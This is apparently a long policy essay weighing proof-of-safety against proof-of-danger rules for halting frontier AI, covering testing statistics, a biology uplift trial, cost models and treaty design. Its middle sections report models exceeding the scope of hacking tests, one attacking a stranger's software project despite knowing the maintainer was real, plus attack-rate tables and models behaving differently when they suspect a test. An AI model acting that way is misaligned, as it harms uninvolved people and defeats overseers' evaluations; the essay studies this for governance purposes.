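| Who carries the burden | Commerce Department | Secretary of Commerce, at the hearing and at each renewal | Secretary of Homeland Security to start a shutdown; in effect the developer to end one |
| Standard | A judge, without deference, must find a foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk and weigh the harm of a block | "Adequate evidence" of an imminent catastrophic risk; a court asks only whether a final order is reasonable and lawful | The Secretary determines that an incident has occurred; no stated standard of proof |
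| Who decides | Federal court | Secretary of Commerce, with later court review | Secretary of Homeland Security, with later court review |
| How a block ends | By court decision | It lapses after 45 days (provisional) or 90 days (final) unless the Secretary makes the required findings again, or the Secretary or a court ends it sooner | The Secretary withdraws it or a court overturns it; no expiry date |

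## What can present tests show about danger or safety?

Showing that a model can do something is easier than showing that it can't. If testers get a model to guide a novice through a dangerous procedure even once, they have established that it has the ability. A thousand failed attempts wouldn't establish that it lacks the ability, because someone with a better prompt may still succeed. Scholefield and colleagues note that changing the prompts can significantly alter a model's test results, and that nobody can anticipate every scenario in which AI could cause harm. They cite a 2024 statement by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe.

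Proving danger is also hard in practice, because a model can succeed at a test without being dangerous, though it seems easier than proving safety because evaluators need only one clear success.

### How much does a clean record prove?

Suppose that each trial of a system has the same chance p of ending in failure, and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

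(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. A hundred clean trials therefore show only that the failure rate is below about 3%. Lowering the bound to 2 in 100,000, the figure in Barten's column, takes about 150,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, the testers need about 240,000 in total to reach the same bound.

Barten's figure is also a yearly risk, so each trial would have to be a system running for a year in realistic conditions. The developer would need about 150,000 system-years without a failure. Buhl and colleagues use a limit of one in ten million a year as an example, and meeting that would take 30 million system-years without a failure.

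A company could run 150,000 copies of its model for one year instead, but the copies would share the same flaws. If they would all misbehave during a war or a financial crash, and neither happens that year, 150,000 clean records provide little more evidence of safety than one. By then, the company would probably also want approval for a newer model.

A figure this low therefore has to rest on argument and modelling. A developer might estimate a 1% chance per year that its model attempts something catastrophic, a 1% chance that the attempt gets past the safeguards, and a 20% chance that people then can't regain control. Multiplied together, these give 2 in 100,000. Testing can inform the estimates, since about 300 clean trials are enough to bound a rate at 1%. But the safeguards figure would come from staged attempts, and a model that was able and inclined to make a real one might be much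 harder to stop. If the safeguards failed half the time against such a model, the risk would be 1 in 1,000 a year, fifty times the limit. Running more staged attempts wouldn't settle whether they were realistic enough, so a regulator would have to judge that.

### Passing a dangerous test

Scholefield and colleagues also report that Luca Righetti wants more convincing tests, because a model can pass a test for a dangerous capability without being dangerous, although one that fails is probably safe as far as that risk is concerned. He suggests starting from an ideal experiment, such as a randomised trial with non-experts, and working backwards to tests that are both practical and convincing.

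Righetti later became a senior author of a trial along these lines, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked in a real laboratory on five tasks that together model producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

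Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. The AI group succeeded more often on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further through each procedure. When the researchers pooled the results afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

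By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. A regulator who had seen only that result might have expected the laboratory group to do far better than it did. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not notice when a model's answer is wrong, or know what to ask next. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to copy from a video than from text.

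However, the laboratory trial was too small to show that AI made no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A rough calculation suggests that a trial would need about 900 people to have a 90% chance of detecting that doubling, if people without AI finished at the same rate as in this trial.

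### What the null result supports under each rule

Under a proof-of-danger rule, an evaluator who relied on this trial would have failed to stop the models of mid-2025. The developers would not have had to show that the trial was large enough to rule out a serious effect.

Under a proof-of-safety rule, a developer could cite the trial only as evidence that those models probably did not make a novice more than about 2.6 times as likely to succeed at a typical laboratory task. This might be enough if the regulator's limit were a threefold increase, but not if it were 50%.

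Even the limited claim is about laboratory skill, while the regulator would want to know the risk of an attack. The trial may have been easier than a real attempt, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to it never uploaded an image for a model to examine, so a determined attacker might get more out of the same models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

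The result is also weak evidence about the models of late 2026, including those that Anthropic judges able to help make known biological or chemical weapons. A developer that cited the 2025 trial as evidence that a current model is safe would have to explain why the improvements since then don't matter. An evaluator who wanted to prove that a current model is dangerous would need a new trial, probably a much larger one.

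### When models suspect a test

Capability tests are meant to show what a model can do when someone is trying to get the most out of it. It is harder to test how a model will behave when left to itself, because it may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

In July 2026, UK AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 hacking exercises with access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise's scope in ways that affected real people or organisations. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

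The model had described the people it was targeting as part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the incident in a simulation to find out whether better information would have stopped the attack. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to the model's summary of its earlier work, indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. With all 16 added, Mythos 5 continued the attack in each of 25 runs. When the researchers asked it directly, it often said that the attack would harm a real person.

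Evaluators will seldom get a clearer demonstration of misbehaviour than this incident, but it might still not meet the burden under a proof-of-danger rule. It shows that the model would attack a stranger's project to complete a task, without showing an imminent risk of catastrophe. The AI Kill Switch Act might not count the incident at all, because it happened during structured testing.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether the behaviour was more general by putting eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, several times each. They measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and read the models' written reasoning to see why they did not try in other runs.

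| Model | Runs | Share of runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
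| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Two models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5, made no attacks in 500 and 300 runs respectively. The 3/n rule gives upper bounds of 0.6% and 1% on their attack rates. These bounds are too low because the runs repeat the same 100 scenarios and so aren't fully independent. If a model always did the same thing in a given scenario, its runs would count as only 100 trials, and the bound would be 3%.

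GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met or expected practical obstacles, so it might attack an easier target. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task, which is more reassuring. But Anthropic's newer models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test (a test of whether they behave as intended). Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

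A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also weaken evidence of danger. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that its software tools were returning fabricated results. If it attacked because it thought no real people were involved, its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack outside a test. A developer contesting a halt would make this argument.

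Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. This seems right, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises that a situation is real can do harm whenever it fails to. Mythos 5 said that a real person was simulated, and OpenAI found models reasoning that they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work was real. But the recommendation doesn't make the 32% an estimate of how often the model would attack in ordinary use.

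Evaluators also cannot be sure what a model suspects. They rely on its written reasoning and its answers to questions, and Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clear way to verify either. In earlier tests, UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview actively continued an attempt at sabotage 7% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.7 never did. UK AISI advised caution about those results too, because models increasingly recognise tests and the tests cover only some kinds of misbehaviour.

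### METR's review of Anthropic's case

Mythos 5 was also one of the main models in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Part of the report's argument is that the models are unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that broadly affects their behaviour. Anthropic considers such misalignment "unlikely" based on its experience with earlier models, and separately "unlikely" based on its alignment tests of the current ones. It also considers it "somewhat unlikely" based on each of two arguments about how training can go wrong. From all four, Anthropic concludes that such misalignment is "very unlikely".

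Combining the four arguments is reasonable if they could fail separately. But if models behave better when they recognise a test, Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its tests of current ones could both overstate how safe the models are. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the report that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

METR reviewed this part of the risk report in October. The best guess in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that the methods behind the assessment would detect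 a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing. Deeper access might have resolved some of their doubts, but not necessarily led to a firm answer. METR later had extensive access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and it still found much of the evidence ambiguous.

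A developer that argues its model is safe because it is too weak to cause a catastrophe also has to show this again as its models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The developer may therefore find it harder to show that its next model is still too weak, even if it is.

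How a regulator should respond to METR's review depends on the standard of proof. If the developer had to show only that the risk was more likely than not to be acceptable, the reviewers' best guess could be enough, and development would continue whether the burden fell on the developer or the evaluator. If the developer had to be 95% sure the risk was acceptable, a report that is "far from adequate" for ruling out misalignment would not meet the standard. An evaluator who had to be 95% sure of danger would not meet it either, because the reviewers thought the risk was probably low.

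Tests can settle some questions. For example, UK AISI can reproduce Mythos 5's misbehaviour at will. But much of the current evidence is too weak to show, to a demanding standard, either that the most capable models pose an acceptable risk of catastrophe or that they don't, so whether development continues depends on the default.

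## Which errors does each rule make, and what do they cost?

If nobody can show whether a model is dangerous, a rule that requires proof of safety may stop an acceptably safe model (a false halt), while a rule that requires proof of danger may let a dangerous one go ahead (a missed danger). When the standards of proof are equally demanding, the first rule produces more false halts and the second produces more missed dangers. The choice between them therefore depends on how often each error would happen and how much harm it would do.

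### When is a halt worth its cost?

As before, p is the decision-maker's probability that a model is dangerous. Let C be the loss from a false halt, which is mostly the benefits people miss while they wait for a safe model. Let H be the loss from a missed danger, which is the harm the model does minus any good it does. C and H must be in the same unit, such as dollars or lives.

Halting is a mistake only if the model is safe, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C. Continuing is a mistake only if the model is dangerous, so its expected cost is pH. Halting is better when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

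p > C/(C + H).

If a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false halt, a regulator should halt any model with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. By the same formula, a regulator who must be 95% sure of danger before halting a model treats a false halt as 19 times as bad as a missed danger, which is hard to defend for a model that might help someone start a pandemic.

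### A worked example

Suppose developers build 1,000 models, of which 20 are dangerous. (These figures are invented, and nobody knows how accurate real tests are.)

Under the proof-of-danger rule, evaluators use a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. They miss 4 of the 20 dangerous models and halt 49 of the 980 safe ones. Under the proof-of-safety rule, each developer must demonstrate that its model is safe, and 60% of safe models and 2% of dangerous ones pass. On average, 0.4 dangerous models get through and 392 safe ones stay halted.

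Errors lead to losses of 4H + 49C under the proof-of-danger rule and 0.4H + 392C under the proof-of-safety rule. The proof-of-safety rule does better when 3.6H is greater than 343C, which means H must be more than about 95 times C. Changing a single assumption can greatly change that threshold.

| Change to the example | Proof of safety does better once H exceeds |
|---|---|
| No change | 95 × C |
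| 100 of the models are dangerous, not 20 | 18 × C |
| Only 2 of the models are dangerous | 970 × C |
| 90% of safe models pass the demonstration, not 60% | 14 × C |
| The danger test catches 95% of dangerous models, not 80% | 572 × C |
| No model can pass the demonstration | 233 × C |

The last row shows the case critics have in mind when they call the rule a ban. Even in that case, the rule can be the better of the two, but only if missing a danger would be very harmful.

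Whether H is 95 times C depends on the hazard. The harm thresholds in two of the 2026 US bills start at $1 billion. If a missed danger cost that much and a false halt cost $50 million, the ratio would be only 20, and the proof-of-danger rule would do better. If each missed danger instead carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of human extinction, the expected loss would be 800,000 lives. Even if each false halt delayed treatments that would have saved 8,000 people, the ratio would be 100, just enough to favour proof of safety. A treaty could reasonably require proof of danger for ordinary cyberattacks and proof of safety for loss of control.

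It could also combine the rules, as some if-then commitments do, by requiring the safety demonstration only from models that the danger test flags. If the two results are independent, this combination misses 4.3 dangerous models and halts only about 20 safe ones. It costs less than the plain proof-of-danger rule until H reaches about 92 times C. However, it can't catch dangerous models that the first test misses, because they never face the second.

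The example also assumes that developers build the same models under either rule. But having to demonstrate safety might lead them to build safer models, or to give up on safe ones they think would be hard to defend.

### Does a regulator who weighs costs need a burden of proof?

The formula seems to make the burden of proof unnecessary. A regulator can always estimate p, however poor the evidence, and can also estimate C and H. It should then choose the option with the lower expected cost. No case is inconclusive, because p is either above or below C/(C + H), and if they are equal, both options have the same expected cost.

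This works for a single decision on evidence the regulator already has. But developers hold much of the evidence about their frontier models, and what they disclose depends on what they expect to happen if they disclose nothing.

Hay and Spier (1997) give an example in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*. Both sides in a lawsuit have evidence that settles the case, and both expect the judge to rule for the plaintiff if neither produces it. A defendant whom the evidence clears will produce it, so a judge who sees no evidence should conclude that the defendant is at fault, whether the law requires 1% confidence or 99%. If both sides instead expect the defendant to win by default, the plaintiff will produce any evidence that helps, and the absence of evidence suggests that the defendant did nothing wrong. Hay and Spier note that the absence of evidence can support either conclusion even when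 the judge simply follows the probabilities. The burden of proof establishes which side everyone expects to win by default.

With AI, the inspector usually has no copy of the evidence. Suppose a developer's records show whether its model is safe. If developers expect a halt unless they share their records, those with safe models will share them, and a refusal will be strong evidence of danger. If they expect to continue regardless, even developers with safe models have little reason to share them, and a regulator can infer almost nothing from a refusal. A regulator who weighs probabilities still has to tell developers how it will treat a refusal, which amounts to assigning a burden of proof. The regulator can infer less from a refusal, however, when even the developer of a safe model has no convincing evidence of safety, as is often true now.

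Developers also decide which evidence to create. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, argues that when the government bears the burden, firms gain by not studying their products' risks, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls "strategic ignorance". When firms bear the burden, they must do that research before they can sell the product. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) finds similar reasoning behind many proposals to put the burden on AI providers, who know more about their models than regulators do. But it shows that regulators can put the idea into practice for only some kinds of requirement.

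None of this automatically favours requiring proof of safety. Hay and Spier would assign the burden to minimise the expected cost of presenting evidence, which depends on how often each side is right and what the evidence costs each side. If only 20 of 1,000 models are dangerous, putting the burden on developers requires proof of safety for 980 models, while putting it on evaluators requires proof of danger for only 20. By that test, evaluators should bear the burden unless proving a model dangerous costs them more than 49 times what proving one safe costs a developer. But the test ignores the consequences of wrong decisions and assumes that either side could present the evidence if it had to.

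People also disagree about how likely danger is before any test. Suppose two governments agree that H is 99 times C, so each should halt if the chance of danger is above 1%. One starts from a 0.2% chance that a new model is dangerous and the other from 10%. An inconclusive test barely changes either estimate, so under the formula the first government should continue and the second should halt. They could agree in advance on who loses in such a case, but their different starting estimates would make that hard to negotiate too.

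### Irreversible harm and the precautionary principle

The main argument for proof of safety tries to avoid these disputes over numbers:

1. Some future models might cause a catastrophe that nobody could undo, such as human extinction.
2. Nobody knows how likely that is.
3. Governments can lift a halt later, if evidence of safety arrives.
4. When one mistake is permanent, the other is temporary and the odds are unknown, it is better to risk the temporary one.
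5. Developers should therefore stop until they show that the risk is acceptable.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, start from the first two premises and conclude that international law already obliges states to regulate AI. They rely on the precautionary principle, which they take to mean that governments should not postpone preventive measures for lack of full scientific certainty if delay may have irreversible consequences. The principle supports a duty on governments to act, but not necessarily a duty on developers to prove safety. A government could fulfil its duty with a proof-of-danger rule that let inspectors halt a model on fairly weak evidence.

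The principle comes in many versions. The wording of the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, is close to that of Druzin and colleagues. Applegate's *The Taming of the Precautionary Principle* describes a more demanding version, in which governments should restrict activities with uncertain but potentially serious harms until they have largely resolved the uncertainty. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, explicitly puts the burden of proof on "the proponent of the activity, rather than the public".

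Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts weak versions of the principle but rejects strong ones, which forbid any step that might cause serious harm until someone shows it is safe. Such a rule also forbids regulation, because regulation can cause serious harm. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. Strict drug approval keeps harmful drugs away from patients but also delays useful ones. Sunstein therefore calls the principle paralysing, and thinks it seems to give guidance only because people look at one hazard at a time and fear losses more than they value equal gains. The same argument applies to AI, since nobody can prove that halting a model won't delay a cure.

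Sachs replies that the strong principle puts a burden only on those who want to begin an activity that poses a serious threat. Legislators decide which activities those are and what their proponents must show. They could let a developer proceed if it shows that a model's benefits outweigh its risks. US drug licensing already works on the strong principle, and regulators still approve drugs. Sachs adds that a government may also be paralyzed if it must weigh every trade-off before it acts.

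Sachs is right that a proof-of-safety treaty would give clear instructions. But given Sunstein's objection, the treaty's supporters still need a reason to put the burden on development rather than on halting. "Better safe than sorry" isn't enough when both options carry risks. They have to argue that a missed danger would be much worse than a false halt, or much harder to reverse.

Sunstein also offers some support for caution about rare disasters. Most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $1,980, even though the gamble costs 20 cents less on average. A government that shared this attitude would halt models at a lower probability of danger than C/(C + H). Sunstein doesn't think this justifies the strong principle, since a halt can also carry a small chance of disaster.

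### What does a halt give up?

The third premise of the precautionary argument, that a halt is temporary, is only partly true. A government can lift a halt, but it can't bring back people who died waiting for a treatment that a safe model would have helped discover. The halt itself is also permanent if no developer can ever meet the condition for relaxing it.

Opponents of proof of safety argue that advanced AI will bring large benefits, that the rule will stop many safe models, and that people who need those benefits soon will lose them permanently. The first two premises are plausible, but C, the loss from a false halt, is only the extra benefit the next frontier model would have provided during the halt, not the value of AI as a whole. Under most proposals, people could keep using existing models and any below the compute threshold. This loss might be small if current models can do most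 of the same work, or large if the new model is the first that can solve an important problem.

Delay can also leave people exposed to dangers that AI would have reduced. Suppose other threats, such as pandemics, carry a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year, and a safe advanced model would halve it. A year's halt then adds 0.05 percentage points to the risk from those threats. The halt reduces the overall risk only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than that. Even people who fear AI much more than pandemics need to make this comparison, though they will easily conclude that the halt reduces the overall risk.

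There are also options between full release and a complete halt. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) build an economic model in which developers differ in how dangerous they think their products are, and the regulator can't observe these beliefs. In this model, a two-stage policy produces the best outcome, while a tax on expected harm does not. The regulator first chooses between immediate release and testing in a sandbox, a restricted environment, and then uses what it learns to decide whether to release the system or withdraw it. A treaty could allow limited tests while barring general release, which would reduce the losses from false halts.

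This depends on being able to reverse the first step. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies activities where some of the evidence appears only after they begin, when undoing them is costly. A company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers if something goes wrong, but it can't withdraw published weights, and nobody can reverse extinction. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani, 2022) compares prior approval with later withdrawal and legal liability, and concludes that approval should be lenient wherever regulators use it. The paper finds that this fits areas such as product safety and antitrust, but in those areas a regulator usually survives its mistakes and can act again.

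### Would earlier technologies have passed?

In a 2023 online exchange about pausing frontier AI, a supporter of a pause said AI companies should bear the burden of proof. A critic answered that inventors had almost never had to prove a technology safe before developing it. Controls usually came after people had used a technology and seen the harm, as with asbestos, leaded petrol and the pesticide DDT. The US Food and Drug Administration began requiring proof of safety only in 1938. The critic argued that requiring such proof for every earlier technology would have prevented an enormous amount of innovation, so AI should face that requirement only if someone first shows that it is different.

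Others in the exchange replied that builders and toymakers must meet safety standards, and that exempting the people who know most about a system gives them a bad incentive. The critic answered that those standards came after decades of experience. A further reply was that hardly any earlier technology could plausibly have threatened human survival, with nuclear weapons and some biological weapons research among the exceptions.

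The historical claim is probably right about many useful technologies, but the critic's own examples also show how much damage learning from harm can allow. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that regulators often disregarded possible harms, such as asbestos causing lung disease, because nobody had proved the link. By the time someone did, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. The historical record is also biased, because it contains only mistakes that humanity survived. It is good evidence about C, the benefits that caution might have delayed, but much weaker evidence about H for a technology that could cause extinction.

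The critic also wanted to wait for concrete harms because theoretical arguments about new technologies are notoriously unreliable. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, points out that ideally nobody will ever have evidence of a catastrophe, and recommends if-then commitments instead of waiting for it. There is also more than theory to go on now, including Mythos 5's behaviour in testing.

One participant proposed splitting the burden. Critics of AI would first have to show that it could be dangerous in principle, which this participant thought they had already done. Developers would then have to show that each system was safe. The critic of the pause found this reasonable, but thought a pause demanded proof that AI in general was safe, whereas a licensing agency would examine each product. A supporter of a pause replied that any workable version would let a developer proceed once it had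 proved its own system safe, so the real disagreement was about the default. If the burden were split this way, the innovation objection would still protect new technologies that nobody has shown to be dangerous in principle, but would no longer protect a frontier model.

### Handing the lead to a less careful developer

An AI halt may stop a careful company and leave the lead to a careless one, much as coal replaced nuclear power in Sunstein's example. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) lists a shift of frontier development to less-governed countries as a possible harm of its own proposal. It suggests limiting this shift by bringing countries' rules closer together and linking them to export controls.

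Let q be the probability that a halt leads a rival to release a dangerous model that it would not otherwise have released. Halting now costs (1 − p)C + qH, while continuing still costs pH. Halting is better only when

(p − q)H > (1 − p)C.

If q is at least as large as p, halting is never better, however terrible the catastrophe would be, because its harm, H, is on both sides of the comparison. Suppose the careful company's model has a 2% chance of being dangerous, so p is 2%. If halting it gives a careless rival a 50% chance of taking the lead, and the rival's model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, then q is 2.5%, and halting raises the risk of catastrophe.

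Displacement weakens the case for proof of safety more than the case for proof of danger, because proof of safety halts more models. In the worked example, it halts about 412, while proof of danger halts 65. If each halt has a 1% chance of producing a dangerous model elsewhere, proof of safety leads to about 4.5 missed dangers in total and proof of danger to about 4.7. Proof of safety then does better only if H is more than about 2,560 times C, up from 95 times without displacement. If the chance is a little over 1%, proof of safety no longer leads to fewer missed dangers.

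However, q includes only the danger that the halt adds. If the rival would have released the same model anyway, halting the careful company still removes one source of danger. A halt might even slow the rival, if it had been copying the leader's work. To justify continuing, the company therefore has to argue that someone else will build the model because of the halt, or will build it less safely, and not just that someone else will build it. Every developer has an interest in believing this about its competitors, and a regulator may find the claim as hard to check as the model's safety.

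A treaty that covered all the leading developers would make q much smaller, since the companies best able to take the lead would face the same rule. Displacement is a much greater concern for a single country that adopts a proof-of-safety rule, especially if its own developers are the most careful.

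## How fast can each rule stop development and restart it?

A regulator can make the right decision about a model but make it too late. The stopping delay is the time between when a dangerous capability appears and when development halts. The restarting delay is the time between when developers become able to build a system safely and when they get permission to build it. A proof-of-safety rule tends to shorten the stopping delay and lengthen the restarting delay, while a proof-of-danger rule tends to do the opposite.

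### From a new danger to a halt

Under a proof-of-danger rule, the halt comes at the end of five steps.

| Step | Proof-of-danger rule | Proof-of-safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| The capability appears | Development is under way | The bar already applies |
| Testing | Evaluators must look for the capability | Not needed for a halt |
| Recognition | Evaluators must work out what the results mean | Not needed for a halt |
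| Decision | An official or a court must order the halt | Not needed for a halt |
| Enforcement | Inspectors check that the developer has stopped | Inspectors check that nobody exceeds the limit |

The proof-of-safety rule removes the three middle steps only for unapproved models above its limit. If a regulator mistakenly approves a dangerous model, or a dangerous model falls below the limit, someone still has to go through all five steps.

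Legislators can speed up the decision, and two of the 2026 US texts try to do so with 72-hour reporting deadlines, although Anthropic's draft then requires the government to go to court. But recognizing a change in the pace of research can take far longer. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks investigating that pace at Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. On 5 November, METR published its estimate that the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, as measured by a combined score on many tests. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times when METR varied its assumptions about how hard the tests were. The public learned of the change about 13 months after it began. At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic's models would have made roughly two years' worth of progress in that time.

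Some of this delay was unavoidable, because a change in a trend looks like noise until it has lasted a while. Faster research is also a warning sign rather than a catastrophe. But a treaty that used faster research as a trigger and waited for an investigation like METR's would have let development continue for over a year.

Even if a test eventually catches every dangerous model, a long delay in stopping them leaves people exposed to risk. Suppose a dangerous model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in each month that it runs. The chance of a catastrophe is about 12% if the model runs for 13 months, compared with 3% if it runs for three.

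Forecasts from late 2026 leave little time for such delays. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Roughly, this means AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If another change like the one METR found began in December 2026 and took as long to be discovered and disclosed, the public would learn of it in January 2028.

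These are forecasts, and one of the group's simpler extrapolations has the superhuman researcher arriving in mid-2028. Even on that estimate, a 13-month delay would use up most of the time available.

### Harm before release

Some of the harm could come before a release test. Lifland and colleagues worry that a company will use a misaligned AI researcher internally to build its successors. They also think China could probably steal the method for training such a system, and maybe the model itself. A proof-of-safety rule that applies only at release would prevent neither. Regular tests during training under a proof-of-danger rule might catch the problem sooner, so when a rule applies can matter more than who bears the burden of proof.

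Both rules need enforcement. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, find that inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately, but that most other ways of checking compliance need years of research first. Restrictions on internal use are especially hard to check. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could break almost any such restriction by using computers that nobody is effectively monitoring. Lifland therefore wants companies to report regularly on how they use their computing power and independent auditors to check those reports. If governments start preparing these checks only after a model has crossed a tripwire, a halt may take legal effect long before they can enforce it.

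### Should the halt come before the trigger?

A treaty can avoid the stopping delay by halting development before anyone has found a danger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a treaty. The US and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for those above 10²². The draft is stricter than an ordinary proof-of-safety rule in that a developer couldn't exceed the upper limit simply by presenting a safety case. The treaty's technical body could still make exceptions for activities it considers safe, such as medical technology.

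Their main argument is that nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities, so governments should set conservative limits rather than risk overshooting. Recent experience supports this. In August 2026, even the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's model-based forecasts gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. The group now infers from METR's report that AI was speeding it up by at least that much. The drafters of a tripwire could easily be as surprised as these specialist forecasters were.

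Scher and colleagues add that stopping development gets harder over time. Once someone has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe, governments have to control how people run it as well as what they train next. A model that can automate AI research might also find algorithms that need less hardware, which would weaken any limit on computation. Chips also spread to more places, and governments may build secret data centres.

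The argument from unpredictability is a good reason not to rely on a late tripwire, but it is less help in deciding where to set an early limit. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. Their limit is a cautious guess, slightly below the computation used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. They also cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a training run at the limit after two years would produce a model as capable as one that needed about nine times as much computation when the limit was set. Their draft therefore also restricts research into better algorithms, a restriction they admit would normally be a bad idea.

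Critics reply that an early halt would mean losing research and learning. Before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, safety researchers had no general AI system to study, and they spent much of their time on theory and toy experiments. Some supporters of if-then commitments think a global pause in 2023 would have prevented a lot of useful safety research while barely reducing catastrophic risk. Others answer that even a short pause then would have made later ones easier to arrange.

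The draft treaty limits this loss by letting people keep using existing models. Researchers could continue to study those models but not more capable ones, and Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in very capable systems. They see this as a reason to stay away from such systems, because people may not survive a failure, while a critic would see it as a reason to doubt that researchers could solve those problems during a halt. A central question in the dispute is therefore how much safety research on weaker models would carry over to stronger ones, and nobody can answer it without building the stronger ones.

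### Would governments support an early halt?

An early halt also has to win support before any danger has been demonstrated. Scher and colleagues concede that neither the US nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to one. The safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that a pause would be much more feasible with good safety standards and significant evidence of hazardous capabilities.

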